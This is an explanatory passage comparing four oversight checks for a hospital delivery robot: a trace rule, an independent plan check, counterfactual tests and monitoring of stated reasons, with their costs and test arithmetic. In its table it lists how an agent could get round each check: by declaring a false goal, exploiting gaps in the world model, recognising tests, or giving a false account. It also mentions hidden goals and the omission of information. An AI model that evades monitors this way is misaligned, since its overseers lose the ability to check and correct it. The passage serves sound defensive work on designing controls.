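| Order | Check | What the agent could falsify | Main costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Trace rule | Nothing, if a separate device keeps the record | Recording equipment, and useful actions that a broad rule forbids |
| 2 | Independently computed plan check | Its goal, if it declares its own; it could also exploit gaps in the model | Engineers' time to write and update the world model, and some computing |
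| 3 | Counterfactual tests | Its behaviour, if it recognises the test | Staff, volunteers and many repeated runs |
| 4 | Stated reasons | The whole account | Computing, and people's time to investigate flags |

The trace rule sets a minimum standard that applies even if every other check fails. For the robot, it might forbid the horn outside intensive care and allow at most three blasts per delivery. It should be fairly narrow, because a complete ban on waking patients would also stop the robot in B. The limit of three blasts also reduces the computation needed for the plan check. If every blast wakes the same ward, there are 2³ − 1 = 7 sets of deletions to try, compared with more than a million for 20 blasts.

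Most of the work in the plan check is keeping the world model accurate. Someone has to record which doors have sensors, how reliable the sensors are and what patients do when they wake up. A robot run by a language model would also have to submit its plan as a list of actions that the checker can process, and a separate controller would have to block any action not on the list. This would make the robot less able to improvise when a trolley is in its way.

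Counterfactual tests are too slow to run before every delivery, so the hospital should run them before buying the robot and after each major update. They can reveal hidden goals that the plan check misses, such as the one in C, but rare faults take many tests to find. If the robot misbehaves in 2% of comparable situations, 50 independent tests have about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of missing the fault. The hospital would need 149 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

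Monitoring stated reasons can also take a lot of computing and staff time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute it monitors, meaning the computing used to run the models. That figure covers more than reading reasons, since the system also inspects the models' internal activity and tool use. OpenAI expects staff to pause the affected activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false. In the invented example with 40% disclosure, 98 of the 178 flags were false. At ten minutes each, dismissing them would take more than 16 hours for every 10,000 plans.

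A statement that raises no suspicion shouldn't overrule a failed plan check. A suspicious statement about a plan that passed is more useful, because it may reveal a mistake in the world model. Suppose the robot writes that the patients will call a nurse, but the engineers left the nurse out of the model. The engineers can confirm the robot's claim with the ward's staff, add the nurse and run the check again. From then on, the check will catch the plan even if the robot says nothing about the patients. The discovery shouldn't affect the robot's reward, so that the robot has no reason to omit similar information in the future.
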